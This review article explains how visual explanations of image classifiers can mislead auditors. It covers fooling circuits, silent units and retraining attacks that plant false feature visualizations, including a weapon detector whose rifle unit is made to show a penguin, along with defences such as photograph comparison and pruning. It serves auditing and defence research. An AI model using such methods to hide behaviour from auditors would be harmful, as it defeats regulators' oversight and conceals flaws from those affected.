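# Can visual explanations of a model's behaviour be manipulated to mislead users?

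## What do visual explanations show, and when does one mislead?

Visual explanations are pictures that help people work out what a machine-learning model responds to. They include synthetic images that strongly activate one part of the model, coloured overlays on photographs, and simple curves. Researchers use them to study models, and some have proposed that auditors use them to check models that somebody else built. Each picture shows only a small part of what a model does, so two models can produce the same picture and still behave differently in ways it doesn't show. A developer with something to hide can try to exploit this by building a model whose pictures mislead users.

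### A classifier and its units

Much of the research concerns image classifiers. An early example is the neural network that Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) trained on 1.2 million photographs from 1,000 classes in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. The network takes a grid of pixel values and outputs a score for each class. The class with the highest score is its answer, which was wrong for 39.7% of the validation photographs.

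A stack of layers turns the pixels into the scores, with each layer computing new numbers from the output of the layer before. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) describes the usual steps: a layer slides a set of small learned filters over its input, sets negative results to zero, and in some layers keeps only the largest value in each neighbourhood. The whole output of one filter is called a channel. A *unit* is one neuron or one channel of such a network, and its *activation* is the number it outputs for a given input. Because a channel produces a grid of numbers, researchers reduce the grid to one number, for instance by averaging.

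Once training has fixed the network's weights, each unit is a function from images to numbers. Units in the last layer have intended roles. For example, the "bell pepper" unit should output a large number for photographs of bell peppers. Units in the middle layers have no assigned role, so researchers have to inspect them to learn what they respond to. Zeiler and Fergus did this and found second-layer units that respond to corners and fifth-layer units that respond to whole objects such as keyboards.

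An image model is hard to inspect directly because its input is so large. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the size that Zeiler and Fergus used, consists of 150,528 numbers. The model is a function of all of them, and nobody can plot a function of that many variables. An explanation method therefore has to select a small part of the function and draw that. The *display* is everything the method shows the user about the model.

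### Four kinds of display

A *feature visualization* is an image that an optimisation procedure synthesises to make one unit's activation as high as possible. The method goes back to Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*. Writing $a(x)$ for the unit's activation on image $x$, they looked for

$$x^* = \arg\max_{\|x\|=\rho} a(x),$$

where the fixed norm $\rho$ rules out the trivial solution of making every pixel more extreme. The search starts from random pixels. At each step the computer works out the gradient, that is, how the activation would change with each pixel value, and moves the image a little way uphill:

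$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \epsilon \, \frac{\partial a(x_t)}{\partial x_t}.$$

It then rescales the image and repeats until the activation stops increasing. Training a network uses much the same calculation, but changes the weights instead of the images.

This plain version mostly yields noise on large photograph classifiers. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, show the result for the "bell pepper" unit of a classifier called CaffeNet. The network classifies the image as a bell pepper, but it looks like static to a person. Practitioners therefore maximise $a(x) - R(x)$, where the regularisation term $R$ penalises images that look unnatural. Simonyan and colleagues used $R(x) = \lambda\|x\|^2$. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, sort later remedies into three families: penalties on high-frequency patterns,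 small random shifts and rotations before each step (so that only patterns that survive them remain), and learned models of what natural images look like. They made their own pictures in 2,560 steps, with shifts of up to 16 pixels and rotations of up to five degrees. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, still used a similar method, running 1,000 steps on three convolutional networks and on a vision transformer, a newer design that processes an image as a sequence of patches.

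Regularising with a strong learned model of natural images makes it unclear whether something in the picture came from the network or from the regulariser, as both Nguyen and colleagues and Olah and colleagues warn.

The second display uses existing images rather than synthetic ones. The user runs a dataset through the network and keeps the *top natural images*, the ones that activate the unit most; Zeiler and Fergus show nine per channel. (A *natural input* is the kind the model receives in use, here a photograph.) *DORA* (2022) treats these images and feature visualizations as two forms of one method, since both are searches for a highly activating input, one through a dataset and the other through all possible images. Real photographs are easy to recognise, but they contain many things at once. Nguyen and colleagues point out that if a photograph of a bird on a branch activates a unit,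 the user can't tell from the photograph whether the unit responded to the bird or the branch.

A *heatmap*, or saliency map, concerns a single image. The inputs are one photograph and one class, and the output is an *attribution* for each pixel, a score meant to express how much that pixel contributed. Simonyan and colleagues started from the case where the class score is a weighted sum of pixel values, so that the size of each weight measures the pixel's importance. A deep network is not a weighted sum, but close to any one photograph $I_0$ a weighted sum approximates it, and the gradient supplies the weights. Their map is

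$$M_{ij} = \max_k \left| \frac{\partial S(I_0)}{\partial I_{ijk}} \right|,$$

where $S$ is the class score and $k$ runs over the colour channels of pixel $(i,j)$. Strictly, then, this heatmap describes how the score would react to tiny changes in that one photograph. Later methods compute attributions in other ways.

The *partial dependence plot* is older than any of these and suits models whose inputs have names, such as age or income. Friedman (2001), in *Greedy Function Approximation*, defined it as an average. To draw the curve for an input $z$, one sets $z$ to the same value in every record of the dataset, leaves the rest of each record $r_i$ alone, and averages the predictions:

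$$\bar{F}(z) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} F(z, r_i).$$

Repeating this for other values of $z$ gives the curve. Friedman's model of income, fitted to 9,409 questionnaires from shopping-mall customers in the San Francisco Bay Area, has a curve for age that peaks between 45 and 54. That model's inputs contribute additively, so the curves describe their contributions completely. In another of Friedman's models, which predicts the titanium content of garnets, gallium made very little difference where zirconium was lowest and much more where zirconium was high. The single curve for gallium averages over these differences, and Friedman warned that a collection of such plots can seldom depict the whole function.

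### What the authors hoped for

Erhan and colleagues thought the pattern that excites a unit most could be "a good first-order representation of what a unit is doing". They searched for this pattern from nine random starting images per unit. In networks trained on handwritten digits and on photograph patches of 12 by 12 pixels, they were surprised to find that most starts led to roughly the same pattern. On patches of 20 by 20 pixels, the search no longer settled on one pattern. They concluded that it was perhaps unrealistic to expect a simple picture of a higher-layer unit as images grew. Even when most starts agreed, the result was evidence only of what excites the unit most, not of how it responds to ordinary images.

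By 2017 the pictures were far better, and researchers hoped for more from them. Olah and colleagues argued that optimisation can reveal "what a model is really looking for", because it separates the causes of an activation from things that merely occur alongside them. Google Research's *Feature Visualization* (2017), the post announcing their article, described visualising what every neuron in a strong vision model detects. The article itself was more careful. It said that, by itself, "feature visualization will never give a completely satisfactory understanding", and it presented the method as a building block to combine with other tools. In 2018 Google Research's *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* said the method had lacked an account of how the neurons connect to what the network does in practice.

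That caution still applies. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a trade-off between the two image displays. A finite dataset may contain only weakly activating examples, while optimisation can produce strongly activating images unlike anything in the natural distribution.

### When a method is unreliable

*Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) formally defines when a visualisation method is unreliable. A method $m$, which produces a picture $m(u)$ for each unit $u$, is unreliable if two units $u$ and $v$ behave differently but $m(u) = m(v)$. In terms of displays, a *matching function* for $f$ produces the same display as $f$ but behaves differently on other inputs, and a method is unreliable if matching functions exist.

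The paper also states the definition in words, but with the condition reversed. In this version, a method is unreliable if someone can change a unit's visualization without changing its behaviour on relevant test data. A change that meets this second condition can also satisfy the first. Suppose one unit responds to feathers and another to donuts, and someone alters the feather unit so that it still responds to feathers but has the donut unit's visualization. The two units then have the same visualization but behave differently, so each is a matching function for the other.

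All four displays leave room for matching functions.

| Display | What two functions must share | Where they may differ |
|---|---|---|
| Feature visualization | The synthesised image | Activations on photographs |
| Top natural images | The highest-ranked images in the dataset | Lower-ranked images, and images outside the dataset |
| Heatmap | The attributions for one photograph | Other photographs |
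| Partial dependence plot | The average prediction at each plotted value | Predictions for individual records |

It is therefore easy to show that an explanation is unreliable in this sense. A single pair of functions is enough, and hardly any summary of a complicated function would pass the test. How much functions with the same explanation can differ, and whether a user is likely to encounter such a case, matter more. Geirhos and colleagues have a strong result on the first question for feature visualizations. For many classes of function, knowing the highest and lowest points doesn't guarantee a better prediction elsewhere than guessing the midpoint.

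For a display to mislead, the user must also draw a false conclusion from it. This can happen in three ways.

A visual explanation can mislead because someone has changed the model. Geirhos and colleagues added a few units to a classifier so that the visualization of a feather unit showed a donut, while the unit's responses to photographs stayed almost the same. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev and colleagues, 2020) shows that someone can manipulate a model to produce any target heatmap without changing its class probabilities on any of the data points.

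An explanation can also mislead because someone has changed the input rather than the model. Anders and colleagues contrast their attack with two earlier ones, by Ghorbani and colleagues and by Dombrowski and colleagues, in which a tiny change to a photograph alters the explanation but leaves the network's output approximately the same. Such attacks can't be applied to a feature visualization, which starts from noise and uses no photograph. Top natural images and partial dependence plots do depend on a dataset, which an attacker could alter. In *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*, Baniecki and Biecek (2023) sort the published attacks by whether the attacker changes the data, the model or both.

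In the remaining case, an explanation misleads even though nobody has tampered with anything. Olah and colleagues show a single feature visualization, with two eyes and downward curves, that suggests a unit detects the tops of dogs' heads. When they made the optimiser produce several different images for the same unit, some had no eyes, and the common element was fur texture. One of the dataset images that activated the unit was of a spoon. Zeiler and Fergus found a similar case, in which the top image patches for one channel seemed to have little in common until a further technique traced the activation to the grass in the background. An auditor who trusts the developer completely can set aside deliberate manipulation by that developer, but still has to consider that an explanation may mislead by accident.

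### Two meanings of "black box"

The term "black box" has two meanings in writing on this subject. Geirhos and colleagues use *black box* to mean a function whose structure the user makes no assumptions about. The opposite is *structural knowledge*, a guarantee that the function belongs to a restricted class, such as the linear functions. Elsewhere, "black-box testing" means that the tester can send inputs and see outputs but can't see the code or weights, which is more plainly called *query access*.

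Someone who has downloaded every weight of a large network may still have no useful guarantee about the function those weights compute. But someone who can only query a model, and knows for certain that it is linear with $d$ inputs, can determine it completely from $d+1$ well-chosen queries.

Who can produce a visual explanation also depends on their access to the model. The usual feature visualization and the heatmap of Simonyan and colleagues both need gradients, which in practice means having the network's weights. A partial dependence plot needs only a dataset and the ability to query the model. The same is true of finding the natural images that score highest on an output, but not of finding those that most activate a unit inside the network.

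### The developer and the regulator

These distinctions matter most when the person viewing the picture and the person who built the model want different things. Geirhos and colleagues imagine a startup that wants to hide some aspect of its model's behaviour from a regulator. For example, a developer might discover that a classifier uses a protected attribute such as gender, find that removing the bias lowers performance, and prefer to hide it. The regulator audits the model with feature visualizations, a method that Nguyen and colleagues suggested including in testbeds for AI applications.

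In this scenario the developer can change the model freely but cannot control the visualization method, its settings or its random starting image. The regulator can therefore run the method correctly and still get a false picture. Geirhos and colleagues conclude from their experiments that feature visualizations are not a reliable auditing tool for a third party that did not train the model. They say they do not know whether such a deception will ever become realistic, and that they built theirs mainly as a proof of concept.

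The regulator is worse off with query access alone, because the developer then has to supply any picture that depends on the weights and can choose which ones to show. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) describes this problem for counterfactual explanations, which state what change to a person's data would have reversed a decision. Several of these explanations can be true at once, so a provider can often pick one that leaves out the sensitive attribute.

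A developer can also choose among models. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (2026) distinguishes hard manipulation, in which the developer edits a model's parameters, from soft manipulation, in which the developer trains many models and presents the most convenient one. The paper argues that an audit of both the training data and the code would expose the edits, but query access would not. Even that audit can miss soft manipulation, since a regulator who reran the code on the data would get the chosen model again. The argument assumes that fear of penalties keeps developers from fabricating documents or outputs. On this reasoning, a startup with several equally accurate classifiers could submit the one whose visual explanations look most innocent, without editing any weights.

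## Can a network be built so that its feature visualizations show something else?

A developer can deliberately build a network whose feature visualizations look innocent. Geirhos and colleagues built such networks, including the one whose feather unit has a donut as its visualization. Their method works because none of the images in the visualization search, from the random noise at the start to the finished picture, resembles a photograph. The network can therefore process photographs normally but respond differently to the images in the search, so that anyone who visualizes its units gets the planted pictures.

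### The fooling circuit

The construction starts from Inception-V1, a standard classifier. Its last layer has one unit for each of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. One of these units responds to feathers and another to donuts. The aim is to build a new unit that responds to photographs just as the feather unit does but has the donut unit's visualization.

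Geirhos and colleagues add a detector, a small extra network that takes the image as input and outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthetic image. They also add two gates and an output unit. One gate passes on the donut unit's activation, the other passes on the feather unit's, and the output unit adds the two results. The detector's output determines which gate closes. They call this arrangement a *fooling circuit*.

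The gates need no special machinery, because units in such networks already set negative results to zero. Subtracting a large enough constant from an activation makes it negative, and the gate then outputs zero. Let $x$ be the donut unit's activation, $y$ the feather unit's activation, $z$ the detector's output and $k$ the constant. The output unit computes

$$N = \max(0,\; x - kz) + \max(0,\; y + kz - k).$$

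Suppose that an image gives $x = 3$ and $y = 7$, and that $k = 10$.

| Input | $z$ | Donut gate | Feather gate | $N$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | 1 | $\max(0,\, 3-10) = 0$ | $\max(0,\, 7+10-10) = 7$ | 7 |
| Synthetic image | 0 | $\max(0,\, 3-0) = 3$ | $\max(0,\, 7+0-10) = 0$ | 3 |

For a photograph, the result is the feather unit's activation, and for a synthetic image, it is the donut unit's. Geirhos and colleagues prove that this holds for all non-negative activations as long as $k$ is at least as large as both activations. If $k$ were smaller, the closed gate would let through some of the activation it should block. With $k = 5$, for example, the synthetic image would give $3 + 2 = 5$, which matches neither unit's activation.

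The visualization search follows the gradient, so the closed gate must not affect the gradient either. In the synthetic case above, the expression inside the feather gate is $-3$, and it stays negative when the image changes slightly. The gate therefore still outputs zero, and the feather unit contributes nothing to the gradient. The search increases only the donut unit's activation and ends at a donut.

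The planted picture doesn't have to come from another class. Geirhos and colleagues also replaced the donut unit with one whose single filter covers the whole 224 by 224 image and contains the pixel values of a chosen picture. The unit's gradient is the picture itself, so each step of the search adds a little more of it to the image. They planted the *Mona Lisa*, Vermeer's *Girl with a Pearl Earring* and a photograph of puppies, and the search reproduced all three with some distortion. For these pictures they stopped the search after 6 or 32 steps, whichever looked better, instead of the usual 512. An auditor wouldn't choose the stopping point to suit the developer, but the longer searches gave similar pictures with oversaturated colours.

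### When the construction has to work

Geirhos and colleagues also prove a more general lemma. It concerns two collections of images: the natural inputs, and all the images through which the search can pass when it visualizes the donut unit from a random start. Write $p_{\text{nat}}$ and $p_{\text{vis}}$ for the two distributions, $F$ for the feather unit and $D$ for the donut unit. If the two collections don't overlap, and both units' activations have an upper limit, there is a neural network $N$ such that

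$$P_{x \sim p_{\text{nat}}}[N(x) = F(x)] = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad P_{x \sim p_{\text{vis}}}[N(x) = D(x)] = 1.$$

Because the collections don't overlap, some function outputs 1 on every natural input and 0 on every image from the search. A classic theorem about what neural networks can represent implies that a network can implement this function. The algebra above then completes the proof, with that network as the detector and $k$ as large as either activation ever gets.

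A search on $N$ then follows the same path as the search on the donut unit. The starting image is synthetic, so $N$ behaves like $D$ there and the first step is the same. Both searches therefore reach the same next image, and the same reasoning applies to every later step.

The lemma places no condition on the search algorithm, so a better optimiser alone does not protect an auditor. It does require a lack of overlap, and an auditor could violate that condition by starting the search from a photograph or by regularising so strongly that the images become photographic. But such strong regularisation would make it harder to tell what the picture shows about the network.

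The lemma proves only that a suitable network exists, not that anyone can find one by training, so the practical question is how well a real detector can separate the two kinds of image.

### How well a real detector works

To train their detector, Geirhos and colleagues ran 35 searches for each of the 1,000 last-layer units and kept 15 images from each search, taken at different stages. That gave 525,000 synthetic images, from blank-looking noise to finished visualizations. They trained on 90% of these together with the 1.28 million photographs in ImageNet's training set, and kept the other 10% of the synthetic images for testing. The test images came from different units than the training images, so the detector couldn't succeed by memorising particular visualizations.

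Telling photographs from synthetic images turned out to be easy. A network with six small convolutional layers classified 99.49% of the test images correctly, including 99.66% of the photographs and 99.31% of the synthetic images. When Geirhos and colleagues switched off the random shifts, rotations and changes of scale that the visualization method normally applies, the pictures looked substantially different, but the network was just as accurate, so an auditor who varied only those settings would still get the planted picture.

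They then gave every last-layer unit its own fooling circuit, so that each unit's visualization became that of the unit 100 places away in the list of classes. The network's top-1 accuracy, the share of photographs for which its highest-scoring class is correct, fell from 69.146% to 68.744%. The share for which the correct class is among the five highest-scoring fell from 88.858% to 88.330%.

These small losses come from the detector's mistakes. It misclassifies about one photograph in 300, and for those photographs the class scores come from the wrong units. An auditor might look for such failures using photographs unlike the detector's training data. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on two other datasets. On ImageNet-V2, which contains newer photographs of the same classes, the manipulated network gave the same answer as the original for 99.52% of 10,000 images. On NINCO, which contains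 only things outside ImageNet's classes, it gave the same answer for 5,797 of 5,878 images, or 98.62%. The networks therefore disagreed almost three times as often on NINCO, but an auditor would need the original network's answers to recognise the 81 disagreements.

### Silent units

The fooling circuit requires a trained detector. Geirhos and colleagues built a second kind of manipulated network that uses the strength of the activations instead. A search that maximises a unit's activation usually pushes it far above the level any photograph produces.

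The researchers took ResNet-50, another standard ImageNet classifier, and chose a layer in the middle. To each unit's activation $y$ they added the output of a companion unit, $\Delta y$, giving $y + \Delta y$. The companion adds a large negative constant to the weighted sum of its inputs and sets negative results to zero, so it outputs zero unless its input is very strong. Suppose that no photograph brings the weighted sum above 40, and that the constant is $-50$. Then $\Delta y = 0$ for every photograph, and the layer computes exactly what it did before. An image that brings the sum to 200 gives $\Delta y = 150$, which can easily outweigh the original activation. Geirhos and colleagues call the companions *silent units* because they don't activate for any image in the training set.

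The search starts from noise, where the companion is inactive. The companion's filter contains a share of the original unit's filter, so changes to the image that make the original unit more active also raise the companion's sum. Once that sum passes the threshold, the companion becomes active, and the rest of its filter dominates the search and moves the image towards the planted pattern.

In the experiment, all 512 units of the layer had nearly identical visualizations after the manipulation. The network's accuracy on ImageNet did not change, and it gave the same answer as the original network for every image in ImageNet-V2 and NINCO. A user could not learn from the visualizations how the units differ, and tests on photographs would give no reason for suspicion. The method also worked in an earlier layer and in more than one layer at once.

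The silent-unit method also worked when the search started from a photograph instead of noise. The general lemma about fooling circuits doesn't cover that case, but silent units depend only on the search ending at a very strong activation, not on recognising the starting image.

An auditor could get around silent units by raising the activation only to a chosen level, such as the highest that photographs reach. The silent units would then stay at zero, and the picture would reflect the original unit. Geirhos and colleagues accept that a change of this kind could defeat silent units, but they expect a developer who knew about it to adapt, as attackers do in research on fooling classifiers. Stopping early wouldn't expose a fooling circuit, because its detector responds to what an image looks like, not to how strongly the image activates a unit.

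### Networks that are harder to fool

Some networks have had extra training on images with tiny changes designed to cause mistakes. This *adversarial training* tends to make a network's outputs change less abruptly when the input changes, and a strict enough limit on how abruptly they change strengthens the guarantees a visualization can provide. Geirhos and colleagues therefore tested whether their methods still worked on an adversarially trained ResNet-50.

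Silent units were harder to use there because photographs and visualizations produced more similar activations. For some units, a few photographs produced higher activations than the visualization, so no threshold could keep every photograph below it and every visualization above it. Geirhos and colleagues based the threshold on the 99th percentile of the activations on photographs instead of the maximum. Some photographs now activated the companions, and accuracy fell from 63.924% to 63.784%, but the units again had nearly identical visualizations.

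For the fooling circuit, the researchers tested only the detector. They reused the one they had trained on visualizations from the ordinary Inception-V1, and it was still 99.19% accurate. By the first lemma, a detector this accurate is enough for the circuit to work. The result also means a developer wouldn't have to train a new detector for every network. Adversarial training made the manipulation slightly harder in this one network but was far from preventing it.

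### What an inspection of the architecture reveals

Both of these methods add parts to the network, and an auditor can look for them. Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024), in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, point out that feature visualization requires the weights, so an auditor who uses it can also inspect the architecture. Comparing it with the published design of Inception-V1 or ResNet-50 would make any addition easy to notice. A fooling circuit requires a separate path from the pixels to the layer being inspected. The version with the *Mona Lisa* also contains a filter as large as the whole image, and an auditor who displayed its weights would see the painting.

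Someone inspecting the network could also detect the circuit from the original units. The feather and donut units keep their true visualizations, and only the new output unit has a false one. Geirhos and colleagues list this as a limitation of their method and suggest that future work could try to make every unit's visualization misleading.

This inspection works best when a standard design is available for comparison. A company that designed its own architecture could describe an extra path as part of the design, and the auditor would then have to work out what that path does. Geirhos and colleagues think that a trick is easy to develop a detection method for once it is known, but that the number of possible tricks is vast.

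### Retraining without added parts

Bareeva and colleagues replaced the visualization of a chosen unit with a picture of their choice by training existing networks further, which changed the weights but not the architecture.

This method also relies on the difference between photographs and the images in the search. A network's accuracy depends on its response to photographs and hardly at all on its response to noise-like images. Further training can therefore change how strongly a unit activates on images between the usual starting noise and the planted picture, so that steps that increase the activation lead to that picture, while keeping the unit's response to photographs roughly the same. The new behaviour is spread over ordinary weights, with no added detector or switch, so an auditor who compares the architecture with the published design finds no difference.

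Bareeva and colleagues altered ResNet-50 so that the visualization of its "wolf spider" unit would resemble a photograph of a Dalmatian with a tennis ball. The pictures had the dog's eyes, its spotted fur and the green of the ball, but not the arrangement of the original photograph. The unit still separated photographs of wolf spiders from others almost perfectly. The researchers repeated the experiment on ten other output units, and in each case the pictures matched a description of a Dalmatian better than a description of the unit's own class. The visualizations of units they hadn't targeted stayed almost the same, so an auditor who sampled a few units at random would most likely see none of the manipulated ones.

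Their most telling example is a weapon detector built on CLIP, a large network that relates images to text. They deliberately trained the detector to classify assault rifles as harmless. A particular combination of its neurons responds to assault rifles and can be treated as a single unit. Before the manipulation, the unit's visualization clearly showed a rifle, so an auditor who measured how much the unit contributes to the answer "no weapon" could discover the flaw. After the manipulation, the visualization showed a penguin, and an auditor would see no cause for concern in a penguin contributing to that answer. The detector still classified every test photograph of an assault rifle as harmless, and it still recognised 98.04% of other weapons, compared with 99.30% before.

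This experiment shows the whole sequence from a hidden flaw to an innocent-looking picture in a single network, whereas the feather and the donut are only a demonstration. No auditor took part, so the experiment doesn't measure how often people would be deceived.

### Where retraining falls short

Retraining a network lowers its accuracy more than adding parts to it does. In ResNet-50, the example with the Dalmatian lowered accuracy from 76.13% to 75.13%, more than twice the loss from fooling circuits throughout the last layer of Inception-V1. Versions that put more emphasis on the planted picture lost more, with one falling to 71.52% and another to 52.09%. The visualization from the 52.09% version was no closer to the Dalmatian than the one from the 75.13% version. A regulator who sees only the final network can't measure the loss without knowing the original accuracy, and 75.13% doesn't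 look suspicious by itself.

Networks with more parameters can generally be manipulated with less loss of accuracy and a closer match to the target image. Bareeva and colleagues trained 16 classifiers of different depths and widths on small photographs from ten classes, then altered each one so that the visualization of its "cat" unit would resemble a goldfish. The shallowest of the narrow networks lost 50.84 percentage points of accuracy. The four widest lost between 2.23 and 4.93 points, and their visualizations also came closer to the goldfish. Deeper networks didn't always give better results. The difficulty of manipulating small networks is a weak limitation in practice, since the networks that most need an audit are usually large.

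The choice of picture also affects how well the manipulation works. For a "gondola" unit in a medium-sized network, ordinary photographs worked better as targets than a grey image, a pink image or a sketch of a dog. The closest match came from a photograph of a bird on water, whose outline resembles a gondola's. Bareeva and colleagues suggest that a network with limited capacity has to assemble the planted picture from patterns it already represents. They expect a fooling circuit to reproduce an arbitrary picture more exactly, because it has a dedicated unit for that purpose. But a developer who wants to hide a unit's real role has little need for that exactness, because any ordinary picture that doesn't reveal the role will do.

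Their guarantee is also narrower than the lemma about fooling circuits. Their proof that the search converges to the planted picture covers only plain gradient steps without regularisation, and they rely on experiments for the methods people use in practice. They also assume that the developer knows what kind of noise the search will start from, which is easy to guess because standard software uses the same kind by default. An auditor could remove that knowledge by choosing different starting images, but changing the visualization method may not be enough. When Bareeva and colleagues applied a newer method, MACO, to a network in which they had replaced broccoli with sea lions, the pictures still matched sea lions better than broccoli.

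### Comparing the picture with photographs

All of these manipulations preserve the unit's response to photographs, because otherwise the network would stop working properly. An auditor can therefore compare a unit's visualization with the photographs that activate it most. For the manipulated feather unit, those photographs show feathers, while the visualization shows a donut.

Bareeva and colleagues proposed this comparison as a check and tested it on two of their manipulated networks. They ranked photographs by how strongly each activated the unit and compared the top 100 before and after the manipulation. They measured overlap by dividing the number of photographs in both lists by the number in at least one. The overlap was 0.84 for the assault-rifle unit, or about 91 shared photographs, and 0.56 for the wolf-spider unit, or about 72.

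An auditor who has only the manipulated network can't calculate these figures but can look at the second list. The assault-rifle unit had no penguins among its top 100 photographs, although its visualization showed one. The wolf-spider unit had one Dalmatian in its list, ranked first, so someone who looked only at the most activating photograph would have thought it confirmed the false visualization. The check therefore needs a longer list, and Bareeva and colleagues found in other networks too that looking further down often revealed the unit's real role.

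The check also depends on having suitable photographs. An auditor whose dataset contained no assault rifles would miss what the unit responds to. Bareeva and colleagues add that the method relies on labelled test data and may work less well on unusual inputs. A mismatch doesn't prove tampering, because even in untouched networks, visualizations activate the earlier layers quite differently from photographs of the same class.

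### Changing the top photographs

A developer who expects this check can try to change the most activating photographs as well. Geirhos and colleagues note that silent units could change them if the threshold were lowered so that these units became active for the top few per cent of photographs. Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization*, changed them by retraining the network.

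The experiments mainly used AlexNet, an older ImageNet classifier, and changed all the channels of a layer at once. In the fifth convolutional layer, other photographs almost completely replaced the ones that had originally activated each channel most, and accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point, to 56.2%. In another version, which moved photographs of goldfish to the top, many channels had some goldfish among their ten most activating photographs, and some had only goldfish. The early layers were harder to change. They respond to edges, colours and textures that the rest of the network depends on, and even when their top images changed, the new ones tended to show similar things.

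In a further experiment, on bias, Nanfack and colleagues selected 200 units whose automatically generated descriptions referred to people, and retrained AlexNet so that these units responded more similarly to images of men and women. In one unit's top 30 images, the ratio of the smaller gender group to the larger almost doubled. The classifier remained about as biased as before. For the class "baseball player", the gap between how often it recognised male and female players went from 76.92 to 73.07 percentage points. An auditor without gender labels would see more balanced images and might conclude that the model was fairer than it was.

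In the experiments with replaced and promoted photographs, by contrast, the synthetic visualizations stayed largely the same. One channel's visualization still suggested cats when most of its top images were goldfish. An auditor who used both displays would again see that they conflicted, but would not know which to believe.

There is also a limit to how far top natural images can mislead. If goldfish photographs now activate a unit most, the display shows this correctly, and the unit's behaviour on photographs has really changed. Users draw a false conclusion if they assume that the unit responds in the same way to everything else. In the goldfish experiment, the order of the remaining photographs stayed fairly similar, with an average rank correlation of 0.654, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. Looking at photographs from the whole range of activations would help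 to reveal that the unit otherwise behaved much as before.

### Changing both displays, and pruning the network

In *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits*, Nanfack, Eickenberg and Belilovsky (2024) retrained single layers of AlexNet so that most channels in a layer had the same top photographs and nearly the same synthetic visualization. Accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. An auditor who compared the photographs with the synthetic visualizations would not find the disagreement that exposes simpler manipulations.

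It is less clear how much of the unit's original behaviour survives. In the fifth convolutional layer the order of the photographs remained similar, with a rank correlation of 0.746. In the fourth the correlation was $-0.276$, so the order had partly reversed. The visualizations of those channels may therefore be accurate, because the channels themselves now do something else. Bareeva and colleagues raise the same objection. When they applied this method to the wolf-spider unit in ResNet-50, it also reduced accuracy far more than their own method did, to 69.03% in the better of two attempts, and the pictures were further from the target. This doesn't contradict the small accuracy losses in the original experiments, which were for layers inside the network, whereas the wolf-spider unit is an output unit. But it does suggest that changing both displays can reduce accuracy substantially in some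 parts of a network.

Nanfack and colleagues also found a way to expose their own manipulation. They examined *visual circuits*, the parts of a network that contribute most to one unit's activation. To find a circuit, a researcher scores the network's filters by their effect on the unit and removes all but the highest-scoring ones. For one manipulated channel in AlexNet, at least half of the most important channels in each earlier layer were the same as before the manipulation. When they kept only 30% of the parameters, the planted picture disappeared and the visualization again resembled the original. The manipulation had evidently used weights that contribute little to the unit's response to photographs, and pruning removed them.

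An auditor can run this check without the original network or labelled photographs, by pruning the network to several degrees and seeing whether the visualization changes into something else. However, the evidence that this works comes from only a few units in one old network, and pruning might also change the visualizations of networks that haven't been manipulated.

Circuits can be manipulated too. Nanfack and colleagues retrained AlexNet so that different filters received the highest scores. The circuit diagram for a unit then showed different channels, with different visualizations, while the unit's own activations and the network's accuracy stayed about the same. The new diagrams looked as plausible as the old ones. The experiment didn't change the visualization of the unit at the end of each circuit, so it doesn't show that a planted picture on that unit would survive pruning. Changing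 several circuits at once without losing accuracy was also harder, which would be a problem for a developer who doesn't know which units an auditor will choose.

*From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits* (Nanfack, 2026), the journal version of this work, reports results for networks of several sizes, from AlexNet to ResNet-152 and DenseNet-201. Changing both kinds of visualization reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point. In the attack on circuits, the correlation between the filters' scores before and after fell from almost 1 to about 0.6, so much of the original ranking remained. The 2024 version left defences and more robust ways to find circuits for later research.

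## Do feature visualizations mislead when nobody has tampered with the network?

Feature visualizations can mislead even when nobody has altered the network, although the evidence for this is less direct than for deliberately planted images. A fooling circuit works because photographs and synthetic images take different paths through the network. Geirhos and colleagues tested whether this also happens in a normally trained, unaltered network. They found that, in most layers, the activations for a photograph of a cat differ from those for the "cat" visualization about as much as from those for a photograph of a pizza.

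### Comparing paths through the network

Photographs of cats share features such as paws, so they should activate some of the same units in a network's middle layers. If the visualization of the "cat" unit shows how the network recognises cats in photographs, the visualization should activate those units too.

Geirhos and colleagues checked whether feature visualizations mislead in an unmodified Inception-V1. They used units in the last layer because each unit's class determines which photographs to compare with its visualization.

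They fed a visualization to the network and recorded all the activations in a layer, then did the same with a photograph of the class. They calculated the rank correlation between the two sets of activations, and repeated this for other pairs of images and for each layer.

A raw correlation is hard to interpret, because even two photographs of cats produce quite different activations. The researchers therefore calculated two reference values for each layer: the average correlation between photographs of the same class, $s_{\text{same}}$, and between photographs of different classes, $s_{\text{diff}}$. They placed the average correlation between visualizations and photographs of the same class, $s_{\text{vis}}$, on a scale between them:

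$$\frac{s_{\text{vis}} - s_{\text{diff}}}{s_{\text{same}} - s_{\text{diff}}}.$$

The score is 1 if a visualization resembles photographs of its class as much as those photographs resemble each other, and 0 if it resembles them no more than photographs of other classes do. For example, if a layer has $s_{\text{same}} = 0.30$, $s_{\text{diff}} = 0.10$ and $s_{\text{vis}} = 0.12$, the score is $0.02/0.20 = 0.1$.

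Comparing photographs from all 1,000 classes in all 138 layers and sublayers would have taken about 1,800 years of computing. Geirhos and colleagues therefore chose 10 classes at random, made 10 visualizations for each, and calculated the correlation for only a fraction of the possible pairs. They left out photographs that the network misclassified.

The score stayed near 0 through about the first two thirds of the layers and rose in the last third. Two other similarity measures gave the same pattern. One of them, cosine similarity, was fast enough to calculate for every pair in the sample, so the pattern doesn't come from skipping pairs.

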